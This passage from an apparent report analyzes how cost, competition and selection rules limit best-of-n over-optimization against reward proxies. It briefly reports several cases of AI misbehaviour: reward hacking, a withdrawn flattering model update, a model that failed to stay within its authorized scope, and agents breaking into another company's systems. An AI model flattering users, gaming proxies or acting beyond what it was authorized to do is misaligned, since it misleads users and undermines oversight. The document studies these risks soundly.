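Selection at request time also gets cheaper as token prices fall. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA's science questions fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. Across benchmarks and scores, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The data end in early 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which use many more tokens per question.

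Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, counted the tokens that each model, including reasoning models, used on a benchmark. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year from April 2024 to November 2025 among the models that offered the best performance for their price. The estimate for software engineering is based on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. Posted token prices fall more slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that they halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones.

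Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can hold. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the bill rises tenfold. Roughly half of the progress among the best-value models on GPQA came with higher spending, but the share was much smaller on software engineering and competition mathematics.

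Falling prices weaken the cost limit only for a deployer that keeps serving about the same quality of model. If the price of that quality falls tenfold in a year, the chat company's best n rises from 4 to 26. A competitor is likely to spend much of the saving on a better model, so its cost per answer may stay level or rise. Even if its costs rise, it may still be able to afford harder selection. Redwood Research argues that per-task costs have risen because models complete longer tasks, and that the cost relative to human labour has not increased.

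A shortage of computing could reverse the trend. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warns that demand for long-running agents may soon exceed the supply of computing. It expects this to raise the price of frontier models and push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper ones. Fewer deployers could then afford to draw many samples from the best models, though sampling from small models would remain cheap.

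### Which uses cost still protects

Computing cost limits optimization strength most reliably when each answer brings in little revenue, the model is expensive to run, and answers are too short for early rejection to save much. A chat service that selects among several answers to each request fits this description, as does a free product with no subscription income. Such a service, at four samples per request, stays below the hacking threshold of most reward models, though not of the worst ones for code. Expensive scoring also limits strength, for example when people rather than a program must judge the answers.

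Computing cost does little to limit selection on valuable tasks, or on a benchmark of a few hundred questions that a company runs once. It limits selection even less when the deployer distills, which means training the model to imitate the selected answers. A chat company that cannot afford eight samples per request can afford several rounds of best-of-16 in training, and each user then gets a single answer at the normal price.

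Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the price of each test and the computing it used. An outsider can use these reports to detect a high sample count. A distilled model would pass this check even if its training had applied the same optimization strength, because it uses no more tokens than an ordinary model.

An auditor needs both the original model and the proxy to detect optimization strength that was trained into the weights. The auditor can then draw fresh answers from the original model and count how often one gets a higher proxy score than the answer users receive. The rate is one in 17 comparisons for best-of-16 and one in 4,097 for best-of-4,096. Developers of closed models rarely release either the original model or the proxy. Even with both, the auditor would have to decide which earlier version counts as the original, since a company that updates its model every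 few months can describe each update as a small step from the one before.

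## Where competing deployers settle, and what moves that point

A deployer that trains its selection into the model pays almost nothing per request for extra optimization strength, so the strength it chooses depends on its revenue. A simple mathematical model can illustrate this, but its numbers are only examples, and nobody has measured them for a real company.

### A payoff model

Suppose a share w of the deployer's payoff follows proxy reward, because some customers choose by ratings, rank or first impressions. The remaining share, 1 − w, follows true reward, because other customers notice whether the answers are good. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the payoff is

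w·g·d + (1 − w)·d(a − b·d)

The second term uses the over-optimization law for best-of-n. The first treats the proxy gain as proportional to d, with slope g. This is exact for the tilted distribution when proxy scores follow a bell curve. Setting the slope of the payoff to zero gives the distance the deployer chooses:

d = a/(2b) + w·g/(2(1 − w)·b)

The true peak is at a/(2b), and the other term is the overshoot, which is positive whenever w is. With a = g = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5:

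| w | Chosen distance | Equivalent best-of-n | Share of the peak gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.78 | 6,100 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 3.125 | 47,000 | 94% |
| 1/3 | 3.75 | 3.5 million | 75% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 200 billion | 0% |

When g equals a, the share lost is (w/(1 − w))². A deployer that earns a tenth of its payoff from the proxy therefore does customers little harm. At one half, its answers are no better than the base model's, and above that they are worse. The last two rows go well past 10 nats, the furthest that Gao and colleagues tested the law, so they are a guide to the direction of the effect but not a reliable estimate of its size.

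### What cost, prizes and outside harm change

If the deployer samples for each request, computing cost makes it choose much weaker optimization, because the number of samples grows as e^(d² + 1). Suppose each sampled answer costs 0.0001 in payoff units, where the peak gain is 1.25. The deployer with w = 0.5 then stops at about 1,050 samples instead of 200 billion. That is below the true peak, so its customers get almost the best answers available even though half its payoff comes from the proxy.

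Distillation removes this protection. If each round of best-of-16 distillation works perfectly and costs as much as ten answers per request, averaged over all requests, the same deployer stops at d = 4.98, after about nine rounds.

A prize for first place works differently, because each deployer wants to go further than its rival. Suppose w is 0 and two deployers with the same model and proxy compete for a prize that goes to whichever selects harder, as might happen on a leaderboard that ranks by votes. Each gives up true gain by going past the peak, whether or not it wins. Economists call this an all-pay auction, and it has no fixed stopping point. If one deployer settled somewhere, the other would go slightly further, unless winning meant giving up more true gain than the prize was worth, in which case it would do better to drop back to the peak.

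In the standard solution, each deployer picks its loss at random between zero and the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 20% of the peak gain, each loses 10% of that gain on average, so their combined average loss equals the prize. Neither goes beyond d = 3.6. If the leaderboard ranks by hidden tests instead, the prize goes to the deployer closest to the peak, so both stop at the peak.

Harm to people outside the sale lowers the best overall distance without changing the distance the deployer chooses. Suppose each unit of distance does 0.2 of harm to others. The best distance for everyone is then 2, or about 150 samples, where customers lose only 4% of the peak gain. A deployer with w = 0.2 still chooses 3.125. If courts charged it for the full harm, it would choose 2.5. To bring it down to 2, they would have to charge 0.36 per unit, because the charge must also offset the proxy's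 effect on the deployer's choice.

Harm may also grow much faster than distance. When distance rises from 2.5 to 3.125, customers lose 6% of the gain, but the upper limit on how much more likely a harmful answer can become rises from 1,400-fold to 47,000-fold.

### Races in which cutting corners helps to win

The payoff model takes w as given, but a rival's behaviour may change how much a deployer gains by overshooting. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rivals whose choices depend on each other. In it, k teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

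A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/k. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s·e. Against that, the team adds a risk of disaster of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/k. The two balance when

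s = µ/(e·k)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

Information can make the race more dangerous. These are the chances of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
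|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a narrow lead therefore takes almost no precautions.

More rivals can make disaster less likely. If teams know only their own capability, with µ = 5 and e = 0.5, its probability falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

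For deployers, µ corresponds to how much a better model matters relative to harder selection. It is high where customers judge true quality, because a deployer loses few points by stopping a little short of the peak. It is low where the proxy score determines the winner, because the deployer with many more samples wins nearly every comparison, even against a slightly better model. Public leaderboards also bring deployers closer to the case where they all know each other's capability.

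The analogy is loose. Armstrong and colleagues model a single race with one winner, whereas a deployer can change n at any time and win back customers it has lost. The teams in their model also suffer from a disaster as much as anyone else does. A deployer whose answers hurt third parties may not suffer at all, so it has less reason for caution than those teams.

### Markets that reward being different

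When competing deployers select hard on the same proxy, their answers become more alike. Some customers pay less for an answer that resembles everyone else's, and in those markets competition favours weaker selection. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models producers who use AI tools to make content and earn less when others make the same thing.

Suppose two producers can each make one of two products, worth 3 and 2, and that producers who make the same product split its value. A lone producer would always make the better product. Two rivals each settle on making it 80% of the time. Together they serve demand worth 3.6 on average, compared with 3 if both always made the better product. The best shared policy is for each to make the better product 60% of the time, which serves 3.8 on average.

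These policies correspond to different values of β. If the base model makes the two products equally often and the reward is their value, the lone producer wants β as high as possible, the rivals settle at about 1.4, and total demand served is highest at about 0.4. Raghavan proves that, in general, adding producers or penalizing similarity more heavily makes output more varied, but never more varied than would be best for society. Total welfare at the settling point is at least half of the best possible.

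Raghavan tested this with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something in a given category that starts with a given letter. Players who give the same answer share the credit. Six small language models played 25 prompts, with up to 15 players, and each player could choose its sampling temperature. Higher temperatures make a model's less likely words more common. Where there was a temperature at which no player could do better by changing it, that temperature rose with the number of players.

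The best model also depended on the number of players. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With enough players, Phi-3.5 earned more because it could give a wider variety of valid answers. A deployer that optimized for a single-answer benchmark could therefore lose customers to a competitor that scored lower on it.

This pressure is absent in much of the market. A correct bug fix doesn't become less valuable to one company when another receives the same fix. The producers in the game are also paid for real value, so they have no faulty proxy to over-optimize. The result is most relevant to marketing, fiction and art.

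### Users who can choose among biased providers

Competition can also protect users when every provider has the wrong goal, as long as the goals are wrong in different directions. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who tests every provider and then uses only the one that helps her most. They assume that her goal lies approximately in the convex hull of the providers' goals, meaning that some weighted average of those goals, plus a constant, matches hers to within ε in every situation.

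Their example is a doctor who consults medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each model's objective includes the patient's recovery but also favours its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, the biases cancel when averaged, and the condition holds with ε = 0.

If the condition holds, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider would have given her, minus 2ε, wherever the providers settle. Utilities run from 0 to 1. The proof goes by contradiction:

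- Suppose the user gets less than this. Any provider could then switch to the behaviour that a perfectly aligned provider would choose, and she would pick that provider.
- At a settling point, no provider gains by switching. Each therefore likes the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one, and so does any weighted average of them.
- One such average matches the user's own goal to within ε. She must then like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one, to within 2ε, which contradicts the starting assumption.

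The argument doesn't help when the providers share a bias, because no weighted average of their goals cancels it. Suppose each provider's goal is the user's goal plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for flattering her. With weights that add up to 1, ε is 0.15, so the guarantee may fall short by 0.3. Flattery may well be a shared bias, since approval-driven training and revenue from returning users both favour it.

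The theorem also requires a user who can judge how well each provider serves her. If she chooses by how much she likes the answers, its guarantee covers how much she likes them, not her interests. The providers in the model care about what she finally does even when she uses a rival, but a company that earns money only when chosen has different motives.

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of imperfect providers can match a user better than any single provider does. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, representing the user, and under up to 100 rewordings of it, representing the providers. The best weighted average of the rewordings came substantially closer to the original prompt's judgments than any single rewording did. Film ratings and survey answers from real people gave similar results. But rewordings of one prompt err more independently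 than companies competing for the same customers.

### Buyers who test, and published sample counts

A buyer who tests quality directly lowers w. In the payoff model, moving w from 0.5 to 0.2 restores 94% of the peak gain, so a modest change in how customers choose can have a large effect.

However, ordinary tests detect only large overshoots. Suppose the base model solves 70% of a buyer's tasks and the best selection solves 80%. The deployer with w = 0.5 is back at 70%, and the one with w = 0.2 solves 79.4%. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, a buyer needs about 300 tasks per product to distinguish the w = 0.5 deployer from one at the peak, and about 70,000 to distinguish the w = 0.2 deployer. A company that spends a week on trials can avoid the product that has lost all its gain, but not the one optimized slightly too far. If its trial measures only accuracy, it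 also won't notice the extra risk to third parties.

Published sample counts help readers judge how much of a score comes from picking the best of many answers. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 answers will score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the best of 16 from the same model, so a gap of that size between two products with those counts is no evidence that one has a better underlying model. Leaderboards that report cost already give some indication of sample counts, except for distilled models.

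In the race model, publishing capability tends to raise the risk. Publishing sample counts could still help rivals check whether the others are keeping to an agreement, because a sample count shows how hard a deployer is optimizing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, along with building trust and merging teams, as ways to move away from the settling point.

### Selection rules that hold up at larger n

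A deployer can find the peak by calibrating n against a better judge, as HedgeTune does. More preference data slowly moves the peak to a higher n, and changing how the deployer picks the winner can also move it.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of answers that the reward model is unlikely to judge accurately. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. The network's predictions are less accurate on unusual answers. Their rule, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward and picks the answer with the highest result. Training the network requires prompts but no human labels, and computing the error takes about as much compute as scoring the answer.

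They tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 answers per question. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems, and then tried the rule on harder material too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test and rule | Best at any n | At n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, reward model alone | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K, with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% |
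| MATH-500, reward model alone | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500, with caution | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, reward model alone | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard, with caution | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The paper reports GSM8K boosts of 4.2% and 15.5%, but these are relative gains. Caution's best result is 3.3 points above the reward model's best, and at n = 512 caution leads by 9.6 points. The paper also describes accuracy as rising steadily with n, but its figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy with caution still fell by 7.5 points.

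On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary-looking answer worked best. This method reached 22.9% on BigBench-Hard and still scored 22.1% with 512 answers. Part of the benefit probably comes from choosing answers that follow the required format. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000. A more cautious ranking moved that answer to 996th and moved a short correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

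Preferring ordinary answers also penalizes brilliant but unusual ones, so it may give up some of the gains that make a large n attractive on hard problems where valuable answers are rare. Yu and colleagues tested neither such problems nor models near the 2026 frontier.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes a rule that adjusts selection for each prompt according to how closely the proxy scores cluster near their maximum. If few answers score near the top, strong selection is needed to find them, and the paper's theory favours soft best-of-n. If many do, selecting the highest score mostly picks up errors, and the theory favours a gentler rule.

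With scores r between 0 and 1 and a temperature λ, each answer's chance of selection is proportional to

[1 + (α − 1)·r/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes exp(r/λ), the weight in soft best-of-n. At α = 2 it becomes 1 + r/λ, which grows linearly with r. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0 when α is close to 1, 36 times as likely when α is 1.5, and 11 times as likely when α is 2.

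To set α, the method takes about the top √n scores for a prompt and estimates κ, which is larger when more answers score close to the maximum. It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a reference value.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method with up to 1,024 answers on GSM8K, multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, competition mathematics and everyday instructions, using several base models and four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. True reward rose and then fell under best-of-n, and levelled off early under the straight-line rule. The adaptive rule reached higher true reward than the straight-line rule and largely avoided the fall. Hsu and colleagues plot the main comparison but give no average gain, so the size of the improvement is harder to judge than for caution.

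Most of the tests set κ₀ to the median κ over all prompts, so the median prompt gets α = 1.5 however good or bad the reward model is. The method can therefore show which prompts need more care than others, but not whether the reward model as a whole deserves less trust. The estimate of κ is also noisy below about 50 answers, so a chat service that can generate only four answers per request could not use the method.

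Neither rule removes the competitive pull. In the payoff model, a deployer loses a share of the peak gain equal to (w·g/((1 − w)·a))², which doesn't depend on b. If a better rule halves b, the peak moves from d = 2.5 to 5 and the peak gain doubles, but the deployer with w = 0.5 moves from 5 to 10 and again loses all of the peak gain. A better rule protects customers mainly when something else limits n, such as the cost of sampling for each request. A deployer paid for the proxy score also has little reason to adopt a rule that subtracts from it.

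A sounder rule for choosing among answers can weaken protection against rare harms. If its caution leads a deployer to sample 512 answers instead of 16, average quality may improve, but the ceiling on the rate of harmful answers, which is n times the base rate for n samples, rises 32-fold.

### The record of restraint

Companies might also choose to stop raising optimization strength before the point that maximizes their payoff. OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, but the other best-known cases of restraint concern the training and release of powerful models, not how hard a deployer selects for approval or rank. Those cases are still the best available evidence on whether developers hold back when rivals might not.

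In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy closely resembles the race model with public capabilities, in which the leader's safety level depends on its lead. The same model also supports a defence of Anthropic's position, since a team that takes every precaution and loses the race leaves the outcome to a less careful winner. But leads among the top developers are often short, so a pause that requires a significant lead may seldom happen.

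A developer can hold back a model even while a rival is advancing. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The report came six days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5.

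That restraint followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, prompting a Senate investigation. OpenAI could expect to bear the consequences of another such incident itself. A deployer that selects somewhat too strongly for approval faces no comparable consequences, because its customers rarely notice.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Neither company committed to slowing down on its own. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, though Meta had delayed one of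 its models over safety and security concerns.

Embedded evaluators could still affect optimization strength, because a company might give them the original model and the proxy, which auditors need to measure trained-in selection. The reported pledges don't include a commitment to have evaluators look for such selection.

On September 29, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". In October, according to Gizmodo, President Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", but the accord is still voluntary and not legally enforceable.

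If one of two deployers competing for first place voluntarily commits to staying at the peak, the other wins the prize by selecting slightly harder, with almost no loss of quality. Customers of both get better answers than they would from an open contest. The restrained deployer loses nothing on average, because in an open contest its expected winnings would only make up for the quality it gave up. But its rival collects the whole prize, and if the rival can use the money to build a better model, the restrained deployer falls behind in later rounds and its commitment becomes harder to keep.
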